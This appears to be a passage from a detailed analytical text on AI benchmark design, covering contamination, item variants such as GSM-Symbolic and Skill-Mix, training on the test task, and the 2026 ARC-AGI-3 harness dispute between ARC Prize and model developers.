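A developer can target such a benchmark without access to the private items, and *ARC-AGI-3* describes how. A model invents new puzzles in the style of the public ones and solves them, and a program checks the solutions. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will have practised something close to almost any puzzle the designers might have kept private. The winners of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia,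 relied heavily on artificially generated puzzles. Their small model scored 24% on the fully private set of ARC-AGI-2, at a cost of $0.20 per task. The team received no leaked items, and the contest allowed this kind of preparation.

Such practice is not strictly memorisation, because the model still has to find the rule in each new puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* accepts that models have gained some real ability to adapt. But the score then reflects how thoroughly a developer has covered one type of puzzle, whereas Chollet wanted to measure how a system handles problems that neither it nor its developers had prepared for. ARC Prize therefore concluded that private items must be of a different kind from the public ones.

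ARC-AGI-3 follows this rule. Its private games use mechanics that mostly do not appear in the public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had more public tasks than private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* puts the ratio at roughly 10 to 1, while the figures in *ARC Prize 2025*, 400 public training tasks and 240 withheld ones, give less than 2 to 1, apparently because the two documents count different sets. ARC-AGI-3 instead has 25 public games and 110 withheld ones, so developers have much less to imitate, and the public games serve only to show the format. To demonstrate that public scores mean little, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying recorded human games.

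This makes targeted practice less effective but does not rule it out. A developer can still generate many turn-based games on coloured grids and hope that some of their mechanics overlap with the private ones. ARC Prize says its official leaderboard will focus on general-purpose systems without special preparation, but it cannot be sure what a closed model was trained on. The opposite approach is to give every model the same practice before the test. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one, since a gain on only one is a warning sign. This requires the model to score well above chance on the related benchmark, which it did not do in their own test for MuSR.

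### What secrecy costs

Outsiders cannot check private test items for errors. The audits that found faulty answer keys in MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, and broken tests in SWE-bench Verified, depended on access to the questions. A private set may contain just as many errors, but only the designers and anyone they trust with access can find them. Outsiders also have to take the designers' word that the items are varied, fair and no harder for machines than they need to be.

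Testing a commercial model can leak the test questions, because the model runs on its developer's computers and the tester has to send every question to that company. Zhang and colleagues believed that companies do not usually train on such data, but they kept a few finished problems out of GSM1k in case some did. ARC Prize divides its withheld items for the same reason. It sends the semi-private set to companies' models and keeps the fully private set for the contest, where the organisers run the entrants' programs themselves. As a result, the most capable commercial models are scored only on the set that is more likely to have leaked.

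With interactive games, the risk also grows as models improve. For ARC-AGI-3 it was lowest when every model was failing the benchmark, because a developer sees only the levels its model reaches.

### Whether recall should count as intelligence

One MMLU question asks for the name of the fallacy of arguing that a lack of evidence proves something. Nobody can work out the answer, "appeal to ignorance", without having met the term, so the question requires recall. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways of getting a right answer. Memorisation reproduces text almost word for word and fails when the wording changes slightly. Comprehension relies on associations that survive a paraphrase, and reasoning searches through intermediate steps until it reaches an answer. A single correct reply to the fallacy question does not show whether a model has stored the sentence or knows what the term means.

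Accounts of intelligence differ on whether a system deserves credit for knowledge. Knowledge helps a system under Legg and Hutter's measure and on the ability lists of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues and of Burnell and colleagues. People are often tested on what they know, and doctors need to know anatomy rather than derive it from first principles. Chollet's formula, by contrast, counts prior knowledge against a system.

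Broad training also has a practical defence, which Spiesberger and colleagues take seriously. If developers can train a model on every kind of task that people commonly want done, it may not matter to users whether the model could have done those tasks without that training. Spiesberger and colleagues reply that developers should then say openly that they are no longer testing on unfamiliar material. They add that even very thorough coverage of known tasks may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

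Experience with ARC-AGI-3 supports that caution. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Sokoban and Breakout, because part of the screen looked similar, and then chose moves to suit the wrong game. Knowledge of other games often helps people, but these models could not tell when it no longer applied.

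None of these accounts justifies crediting recall of the test itself. Knowing what an appeal to ignorance is helps in an argument, a courtroom or another exam, while knowing that the answer to a particular MMLU question is A helps only with that question. A benchmark can reasonably reward recall of reusable knowledge if its designers label those items as tests of knowledge and report them separately from items that a system is supposed to work out.

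## Making new tasks by varying and recombining old ones

Writing new items by hand is slow. Zhang and colleagues needed people to write and check every problem in GSM1k, while a program can turn one old item into thousands of new ones for almost nothing. These variations protect a benchmark against memorisation less when more of the old solution still works on the new item. Nearly all of it still works after the answer options are shuffled, but a task that combines five skills may need a solution that nobody has written down.

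### Reordering the answer options

A program can make versions of a multiple-choice question by shuffling its options. Four options have 24 possible orders, so MMLU's 14,079 questions give 337,896 versions. For example, the MMLU question about daps, yaps and baps has the options 28, 21, 40 and 30, and the answer is C, 40. A model that has memorised the letter C will fail three quarters of the versions of this question, but one that has memorised "40" will pass them all. Shuffling therefore only detects memorisation of the answer's letter.

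The designer shuffles the options, updates the answer key and runs the model on several orders, but doesn't shuffle questions with an option like "both A and B". A strict scoring rule gives credit for a four-option question only if the model answers correctly in all four of a set of orders, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Random guessing earns credit with probability 1/256, and a model that always answers A earns none.

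Early chat models were sensitive to the order of answer options. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, found gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. They picked those orders separately for each question after seeing the results, which makes the gap look larger than any user would notice. The effect on rankings is easier to interpret: Alzahrani and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that small changes such as a new option order moved models by up to eight places on tests like MMLU.

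### Changing the names and numbers

One of the school word problems in GSM8K concerns Sophie, who has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, 62 toys in all. How many balls are there? Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) at Apple turned 100 such problems into templates for *GSM-Symbolic*. The method has four steps:

1. Mark the names and numbers in the problem as variables.
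2. Give each variable a range, and add conditions that keep the problem sensible. Here the four kinds of toy must add up to the total.
3. Write the solution as a formula, in this case the total minus the blocks, animals and rings.
4. Draw values at random, fill in the text and compute the answer.

Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. Most models scored lower on the new versions than on the originals, by almost nothing for OpenAI's GPT-4o and by about nine points for an early Mistral model. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Scores also varied between the parallel tests, by more than 12 points for Google's Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. The researchers took these results as evidence that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

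Later critics found much of this unconvincing. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models*, pointed out that chance alone makes scores vary between small tests, and that the templates often produced larger numbers than the originals had. In Sophie's problem the original answer is 14, but the template only allows answers of 85 or more. A model may have lost points because the arithmetic was harder.

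The statistical objection is easy to check. A model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of four points on a 100-question test, so the best and worst of 50 such tests will typically lie about 18 points apart. The expected spread is somewhat smaller if some templates are much harder than others, but a gap of 12 or 15 points would still be unremarkable.

Mirzadeh and colleagues ran two further experiments that changed more than the problems' surface details. In the first, they added conditions to each problem. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 79% to 68% with one extra condition and to 42% with two, while GPT-4o still scored 88% with two. In the second, they inserted remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct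 total is 190, but several models subtracted the five. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 points. This is a real weakness in 2024 models, but the experiment had no human control group, so we don't know how many people would also have subtracted the five.

Nwadike and colleagues' account of reasoning helps explain why the extra conditions matter more than the new numbers. They describe reasoning as a kind of search in which the problem determines both the next step and when to stop. An added condition changes the sequence of steps, but every ordinary variant of Sophie's problem has the same three subtractions in the same order, so a model that has learned that sequence does not need to search.

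### Keeping the variants equally hard

Suppose a designer turns the daps question into a template whose numbers can be changed. If 3 daps are worth 8 yaps and 4 yaps are worth 5 baps, then 20 baps are worth 16 yaps, or 6 daps, and most people can work this out in their heads. With 4,186 baps and exchange rates of 17 to 23, the method is the same but many people will make mistakes. If the rates are one to one, the question requires no calculation.

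Designers can limit differences in difficulty between a task and its variants in advance by fixing the number of steps, keeping every number within the range of the original, requiring whole-number intermediate results and rejecting trivial cases. These rules cover only the sources of difficulty that the designer has thought of, so the variants also need testing.

The trial has to separate real differences from chance. Suppose that 50 people try each of 20 variants and that 80% succeed on average. If all the variants were equally hard, the success rates would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points:

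$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

If the observed standard deviation is 12 points, the standard deviation of the true differences is about $\sqrt{12^2 - 5.7^2}$, or 10.6 points. The designer should then find out which variants are too hard, or at least give every system the same mix of variants.

Using language models for this trial would be cheaper, but it would defeat the purpose. If a variant is hard for models because they memorised the original, a designer who removes it also removes the evidence of memorisation. People who have never seen either version don't have this problem. Their results also show how much of a model's drop is due to the variants themselves:

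$$D = (m_o - m_v) - (h_o - h_v)$$

where $m_o$ and $m_v$ are the model's scores on the originals and the variants, and $h_o$ and $h_v$ are the scores of the human control group. If a model falls from 90% to 82% while people fall from 88% to 81%, only one point is left for memorisation to explain. The comparison becomes unreliable near the top of the scale, where a person or a model that scores 99% on the originals has little room to show a difference.

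### Generating tasks from rules

A template needs an original item, whereas a rule-based generator needs only a description of a kind of problem. Reasoning Gym, which Stojanovski and colleagues released in 2025, has more than 100 generators for arithmetic, algebra, logic, graphs and games. For graph colouring, the program works roughly as follows:

1. The user sets the size of the graph and the number of colours.
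2. A random seed determines which points the program connects.
3. The program writes the problem out as text for the model.
4. A checker confirms that no two connected points in the model's answer have the same colour.

The checker needs no stored answer, so it accepts any correct colouring. The designer can also use the settings to make the tasks harder as models improve. On hard settings in 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which did not have the same training in long reasoning, scored 41.5%.

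A program that can make and check unlimited problems is useful for training as well as testing, and Stojanovski and colleagues built the generators mainly for training. A small model that they trained on the algorithmic tasks also gained more than 20 points on the algebra and geometry tasks. Some of that gain may be real transfer, and some may come from learning the generators' phrasing and answer formats. Either way, a later model's score on Reasoning Gym is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems unless its developer discloses whether it was trained on Reasoning Gym.

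Rules can also generate whole game worlds. DeepMind's XLand, from *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), builds a three-dimensional landscape, puts coloured objects and one or more players in it, and assembles each player's goal by joining simple relations, such as "be near the yellow sphere", with "and" or "or". In training, the agents played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. DeepMind then tested them on games and worlds kept out of training, including hand-written versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents scored above zero on nearly all the hand-written tasks. That is a lower standard than winning, but a program that had only memorised routes through known worlds could not have met it.

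XLand's successor added hidden rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind reported that its agent worked out such rules over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did on the same 30 hand-written tasks. This experiment is more informative than the original XLand one because it compares the agent with people. But all the test tasks used objects, movements and kinds of rule that the agent had trained on. ARC-AGI-3's private games avoid this because their mechanics are different, but people have to design each game by hand.

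Generators of this kind work for subjects with exact rules. For textbook subjects, Islam and colleagues use two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro as designer and Claude Opus 4.6 as verifier. When they asked the designer directly for questions on a chapter, many had only a superficial connection with it, so they reversed the order of work:

1. The designer model summarises a chapter as a graph that shows which concepts depend on which.
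2. It draws up a solution before there is any question. The solution is another graph, in which each point is a partial result and each connection applies a concept from the chapter.
3. It writes a multiple-choice question that the solution answers.
4. It supplies any missing definitions.
5. The verifier model checks each step of the solution and confirms that the other options are wrong.
6. The designer model cuts surplus words and references to the chapter.
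7. The verifier checks the finished question, which goes back for repair if it fails.

Checking a written solution is easier than solving a problem from scratch, which probably helps explain why experts found low error rates in these questions. A deeper or wider solution graph would also make a question harder in a controlled way, but Islam and colleagues hardly used this option because the questions were already difficult enough. In early trials, the easy and medium settings had mostly produced questions asking for definitions, so the team kept only the hard settings.

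The designer and verifier models were also evaluated on the finished benchmark, which may favour them. A question that the verifier misjudges is less likely to be kept, and the designer may write questions that suit it. A developer could also run the same pipeline on the same textbooks to produce training material. Regenerating the benchmark would then give new questions of a kind the model has already been trained on.

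### Requiring several skills at once

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) designed *Skill-Mix* to produce more combinations of skills and topics than any training text could contain. It draws some skills and one topic at random from lists of about 100 each. The language skills include metaphor, self-serving bias and elementary physics. The model must write a few sentences on the topic that show every chosen skill, and another model marks the result. Given duelling and those three skills, for example, it might boast through a metaphor, invoke gravity and blame the ground for a possible defeat. GPT-4 succeeded reasonably often with five skills, while most other models of 2023 failed with considerably fewer.

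The number of ways to choose 5 skills from 100 is

$$\binom{100}{5} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98 \times 97 \times 96}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

With 100 topics, this becomes about 7.5 billion tasks. Suppose that each skill and each topic appears in 1% of short passages, and that they all occur independently. The chance that a passage contains a given set of five skills on a given topic is then one in a trillion. A training corpus of 100 billion passages would contain 0.1 examples of each combination on average, so about 90% of the combinations would not appear in it at all. A model that succeeds on most combinations therefore can't just be copying memorised passages.

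This estimate depends heavily on how common the skills are. If each appears in 5% of passages instead of 1%, the expected number of examples rises from 0.1 to about 312. Yu and colleagues therefore also looked at results without the most common skills. Skills also do not occur independently. For example, a passage of comic boasting is more likely than most to contain a metaphor.

Even a combination of skills that is certainly new has familiar parts. There are 4,950 pairs of skills, and each task contains ten of these pairs. A developer who trains on only 1,140 random combinations, or 0.0015% of the total, has shown the model about 90% of all pairs. If the generator is public, the developer can train on far more combinations. Training on a random 1% of the 75 million combinations would leave 99% of them unseen. But each unseen combination has 475 neighbours that differ from it in one skill,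 and the chance that at least one of those was in the training sample is over 99%.

The large count is also no guide to how much evidence a test provides. If a model misuses metaphor, it fails every task with a metaphor in it, so those failures amount to one discovery. Statisticians express this as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $m$ is the number of variants in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. GSM-Symbolic had 5,000 questions in groups of 50. With a correlation of 0.5, they would tell an examiner as much about school arithmetic in general as 196 unrelated questions. Generating another million from the same templates would barely change that.

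A model may also succeed at a combined task simply because it knows each skill. If it handles each skill correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all five right 77% of the time without being especially good at combining them. At 80% per skill, the figure is 33%. The useful measure is the difference between the model's score on combinations and this prediction. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (Hosseini et al., 2024) applies this measure to pairs of school problems in which the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second when they are given separately should solve 81% of the pairs. Most models scored below their prediction, and the smaller and cheaper ones had the largest shortfalls.

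Success on unseen combinations therefore rules out stored answers to whole tasks, but it doesn't show that a system can cope with a skill outside the list. On Chollet's scale, it is evidence of flexibility within a range that developers could foresee.

### Training on small combinations and testing on larger ones

A harder test restricts what the system is trained on. Lake and Baroni (2018), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice and walk left" into sequences of actions. When the commands were split randomly between training and test, the networks got more than 99% right. When the training commands needed at most 22 actions and the test commands needed 24 to 48, the best network got 20.8%. Its training had covered every word and every way of joining words, but it usually failed when the commands required longer sequences.

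Zhou and colleagues (2022) later overcame this failure by using 14 examples in the prompt to teach a version of GPT-3 to break each command into smaller ones and solve those in order. Their *Least-to-Most Prompting* reached at least 99% on the same division. The model had been trained on a great deal of text and code, possibly including the commands themselves, which had been public for four years. The experiment shows what a model can do once it has been told how to divide a problem, but not whether it would have found the method alone.

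*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports the corresponding experiment for Skill-Mix. Models of 7 and 13 billion parameters were trained on texts that combined up to three skills, and they then got better at combining four and five, and at using skills that the training texts had left out. This is good evidence that a model can learn something general about combining skills. It also means that a developer can raise a model's Skill-Mix score by training it on small samples from the generator, so a comparison between two models is fair only if both had the same amount of this training.

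### Families of easy questions

Variants can also test consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark Google DeepMind released in November 2026 for this purpose, contains 544 elementary questions in 136 families of four, 79 of which use images. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Each family has a seed question and three variants, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Only 112 of the questions are public.

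The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right and averaged 85.8% on the main score, family pass^4. According to Faisal, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly in all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) also reports a requirement of 16. If each attempt had an independent 97% chance of success, the probability of getting all 16 right would be only 61%, well below the 85.8% average.

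The models did far better than that, so their errors must cluster. The same 97% accuracy can produce very different family scores:

| Where the errors fall | Families with all 16 answers right |
|---|---|
| At random over all answers | 61% |
| On the same questions every time, scattered over the families | 88.5% |
| At random, but only within 15% of the families | 85% |
| On every question and attempt in 3% of the families | 97% |

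The top five models solved every family at least once, which excludes the last pattern. The two middle patterns both come close to the observed 85.8%. In the first of these, a model fails the same few questions however often it is asked. In the other, it can answer the questions but does so unreliably, which is how Kelly and colleagues interpret their results. Counting the right answers for each question would show how much each fault contributes. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, shows the same clustering. Its 97.8% on single attempts would give 70% of families if errors were independent, but it got 92.4%.

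Faisal reports that DeepMind sampled each question six times, more than the four the rule requires. Six samples contain 15 groups of four, and the usual estimate of a four-attempt score is the fraction of these groups with no errors. A question with five right answers out of six therefore scores 5/15, so one wrong answer removes two thirds of the credit.

The precision of the results depends on the number of families (136) rather than the number of questions (544). The published error margins therefore come from resampling whole families 10,000 times, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. A simple calculation gives Astra's 92.4% a margin of about 4.5 points either way. Differences between neighbouring models at the top may well be chance, but the gap to Claude Fable 5.2, at 73.7%, is too large to be chance.

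How the questions were selected also limits what the scores mean. A seed had to be simple and familiar, and a failure on it had to look absurd. In May and June 2026, at least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. A question that all five models get right 97% of the time would pass this filter 46% of the time. The benchmark therefore contains a higher share of questions that models tend to get wrong than everyday use does, and a 3% error rate here does not imply a 3% error rate on simple questions in general. Perceptual errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

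The seeds also had to be easy for people, so at least three of four human raters had answered each one correctly. The raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the leading models' 96% to 98%, though the models' figure also covers the variants. If the raters' average refers to the final seeds, one of the four was wrong on about 37% of them. A person with 90.8% accuracy and independent errors would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, so people may not be perfectly consistent either. Asking the same person the same question four times would not show whether they are, because people remember their answers. But a control group could answer all four questions in each family once, and its score could be compared with the models' results for one attempt at each.

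## Setting the test conditions: zero-shot, tools and memory

Testers have to decide how much help a system gets during the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest reasoning setting, scored 62.7% on withheld ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 98.6% on the same games with another. It can also be unclear what happened before the test, because researchers use "zero-shot" to mean several different things.

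### What zero-shot can mean

Zero-shot usually means that the prompt contains instructions but no worked examples. Anyone who can read the prompt can check this. Some tasks include examples, as ARC's puzzles do. An ARC prompt is still zero-shot if it contains the puzzle's own examples but no other solved puzzles.

In a stricter sense, zero-shot also means that the model has never trained on this kind of task. A model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions hardly needs five solved ones in its prompt, because it has already learned the format.

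Zero-shot in the strictest sense also rules out preparation by the developer, as in Chollet's developer-aware generalisation. Nobody has prepared the system for the domain by training it, choosing its data or writing software around it. Suppose a laboratory never trains its model on logic puzzles, but tries ten mixtures of training text and keeps the one that produces the best score on a logic-puzzle benchmark. The laboratory has still prepared the model for the test by choosing its data.

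Outsiders can rarely check either of the stricter claims without the training data. Of the 30 models that Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined in *Position*, only 9 came with information on the overlap between training and test data, including 4 whose developers had released the training data. Even a published overlap figure counts only test items, not the quizzes, textbooks and game walkthroughs that teach a model the format. A developer that trained on most of the public web may not know how many of those it used.

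If a designer invents a new kind of task after a model's training has ended, it is more plausible that the model is unprepared for it. Preparation is still a matter of degree, for people as well as models, since many of the adults tested at ARC Prize's centre had presumably played video games before.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard such preparation as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They define training on the test task as any use of knowledge about a test during training. A developer can do this without using any test items, for example by adding questions and answers to the training text, rewriting documents as quizzes or, as with Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, choosing the data mixture partly by the benchmark scores it produces.

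To measure the effect, they compared 56 base models, which have not had the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot. They fitted the scores with

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where

- $A$ is the model's accuracy and $r$ is the chance level;
- $C$ is the amount of computation used in training;
- $c_e$ is the point on the $\log C$ scale at which scores start to rise above chance, and $\alpha$ is how fast they rise after that;
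- $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones;
- $\theta$ is the advantage of the newer models at equal computation.

They chose that date because developers' reports began to mention these practices around then. The newer models' advantage, $\theta$, was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly, some of them from chance level, while the newer ones gained little. The remaining difference between older and newer models was small and not statistically significant. To check the method on a gap whose cause they knew, they trained a set of older models on the task. Those models outperformed copies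 that had not been trained on it, and the lead vanished once both groups had the extra training.

Memorised test items could have produced the original gap, but results from a different question format make this unlikely. In a cloze test, the prompt contains no lettered options, and the model's answer is the option text to which it gives the highest probability. On MMLU in this format, the newer models had no significant advantage. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to Chollet's puzzles) had shown no gap in cloze form, but showed a large one when rewritten with lettered options. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple choice without knowing more.

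The extra training also changed the models' rankings, by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one model moved by 21. The Qwen 1.5 family had looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, but afterwards all three did about equally well for the computation used to train them.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend giving every model the same preparation instead of trying to forbid it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up.

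This is a good remedy for comparing open models on a familiar format. It needs enough suitable training data, and the tester has to be able to train the models, which the makers of closed ones may not allow. It also changes the meaning of the score, which now shows how well a model does after training that most users will never give it. The remedy would defeat the purpose of a benchmark like ARC-AGI-3, which tests how models handle unfamiliar games, because training every model on thousands of similar games would make them familiar.

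The 2026 experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues support the diagnosis, because training on half of the MuSR questions raised scores equally on the other half. Equalising preparation by putting solved examples in the prompt takes fewer resources, but a handful of examples is much weaker practice than hundreds of thousands of training questions.

### The ARC-AGI-3 harness dispute

At the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, ARC Prize gave every model the same five-sentence prompt and no tools. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that the goal was to win, that its reply had to state an action and that the whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The best of the four models at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

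ARC Prize had already hired researchers to build richer harnesses for three public games, then run these harnesses on the whole public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search the record of its own moves. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game `tr87` but stayed at 0% on `bp35`. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that models can read the frames well enough to play, and that success with a specially engineered harness does not carry over to unseen games.

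The evidence for the first conclusion is strong, but two games are not enough to establish the second. `tr87` was not one of the three target games either, so the harness apparently carried over to at least one new game.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI examined its attempts and blamed two features of the official harness:

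- After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. Sol could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them.
- Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 64 × 64 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 frames, while some levels take people about 50 moves.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old messages, used compaction, which replaces older context with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3%, while the number of output tokens fell to a sixth.

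The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared this figure with the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. However, official scores come from withheld games, so the two figures differ in both harness and test set. It is also unclear which set is harder, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, whereas ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones.

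In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might be unfair, but considered this acceptable if testers report settings and costs clearly.

ARC Prize now tests under two conditions. Its Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars, were as follows:

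| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra did better with the adapter and reasoning off than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning. This counts against the idea that retained reasoning explains the gain, because with reasoning off there should be little to retain. Compaction may matter more, but OpenAI and ARC Prize both changed the two features together, so their scores can't be used to separate the effects. The order of the last two results on the Standard harness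 is also odd, but ARC Prize does not average over repeated runs, so some of that difference may be chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced the 99.9%, and news reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made the mistaken comparison.

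The November 2026 results can be misread in the same way. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter, while *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the Standard harness. On that harness, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, almost nine points below Fable, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

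### The model or the whole system

ARC Prize argues for giving every model the same minimal interface, so that a company cannot gain by having better engineers write a harness, the software around its model. A harness can also contain part of the solution, in which case the score reflects the intelligence of the people who built it. Deciding what to remember is also arguably part of the ability under test, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with nothing but its own notes. Astra, for example, wrote notes in a compact shorthand it invented for objects, rules and plans, in which `extend8 to3; retract10 to2` recorded a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. Outsiders can read such notes, but even ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

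OpenAI argues that a test should use the same system that people use. It trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning, so removing that reasoning takes away something they have learned to rely on. An identical interface can therefore handicap some models more than others. The Decoder adds that ARC Prize may have used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already had.

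Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often do not disclose how the parts work together, and the parts may not be separable. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the system performs in use. They acknowledge the drawback that a model seems to become more intelligent whenever someone improves its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

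*ARC-AGI-3* itself gives the strongest argument against a ban on harnesses. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps, began as an outside technique applied to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built the idea into its model o1. Under a ban, the same technique counts as outside help until a company moves it behind its own interface, and as the model's ability after that.

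Chollet's distinction avoids this problem because it depends on what the software contains, not on who runs it. Preserved reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games, and a general toolkit need not contain any either. Strands Agents reports that its open-source toolkit raised Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. Such results suggest that leading models could already learn these games by mid-2026, and that the minimal interface hid much of that ability. The Standard harness is still useful for ranking models from different companies, provided nobody mistakes its scores for the most a model can do.

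### What the human testers had

Neither harness matches the conditions of the human study. People remembered their own thinking from one move to the next, which makes the Provider Adapter the closer comparison. But they had to do every calculation in their heads, without a scratch pad, while a model can refer back to its written reasoning. People could apply what they had learned from earlier games in the same session, whereas the Standard harness carries a model's notes through a single game only.

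With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed people in action efficiency. This is fair for the number of moves, since neither side had a code interpreter, but Astra cost more to run. Its best run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while the human testers cost about $13 per game before bonuses.

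ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let the model run its own code. For `tu93`, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols' movements. ARC Prize treats this as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had no similar tools. To compare the result with human performance, ARC Prize would have to follow Burnell and colleagues' rule and give the testers the same tools.

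### A protocol for many domains

On a benchmark with many domains, small freedoms in the test conditions add up, so the designers need to fix the conditions before the first run. For an invented benchmark of 20 domains with 50 tasks each, they might decide on these:

| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The same text for people and systems, including how scoring works, with no solved examples |
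| Preparation | Developers state what training the system has had on each format |
| Tools | No code or web search; pen and paper for people, since models can write down their reasoning |
| Memory | Two conditions with separate scores: visible notes only, and the provider's general memory features |
| Attempts | One per task in each of three complete runs; the score is the mean of the runs |
| Time | 30 minutes per task for people and systems |
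| Cost | At most $10 per task at retail prices; unfinished tasks score zero |
| Changes | None by people between the first domain and the last |

Testing one system would cost up to $30,000 in each memory condition. A published limit helps only if testers keep to it. ARC Prize's policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, but all 12 Astra runs above cost more.

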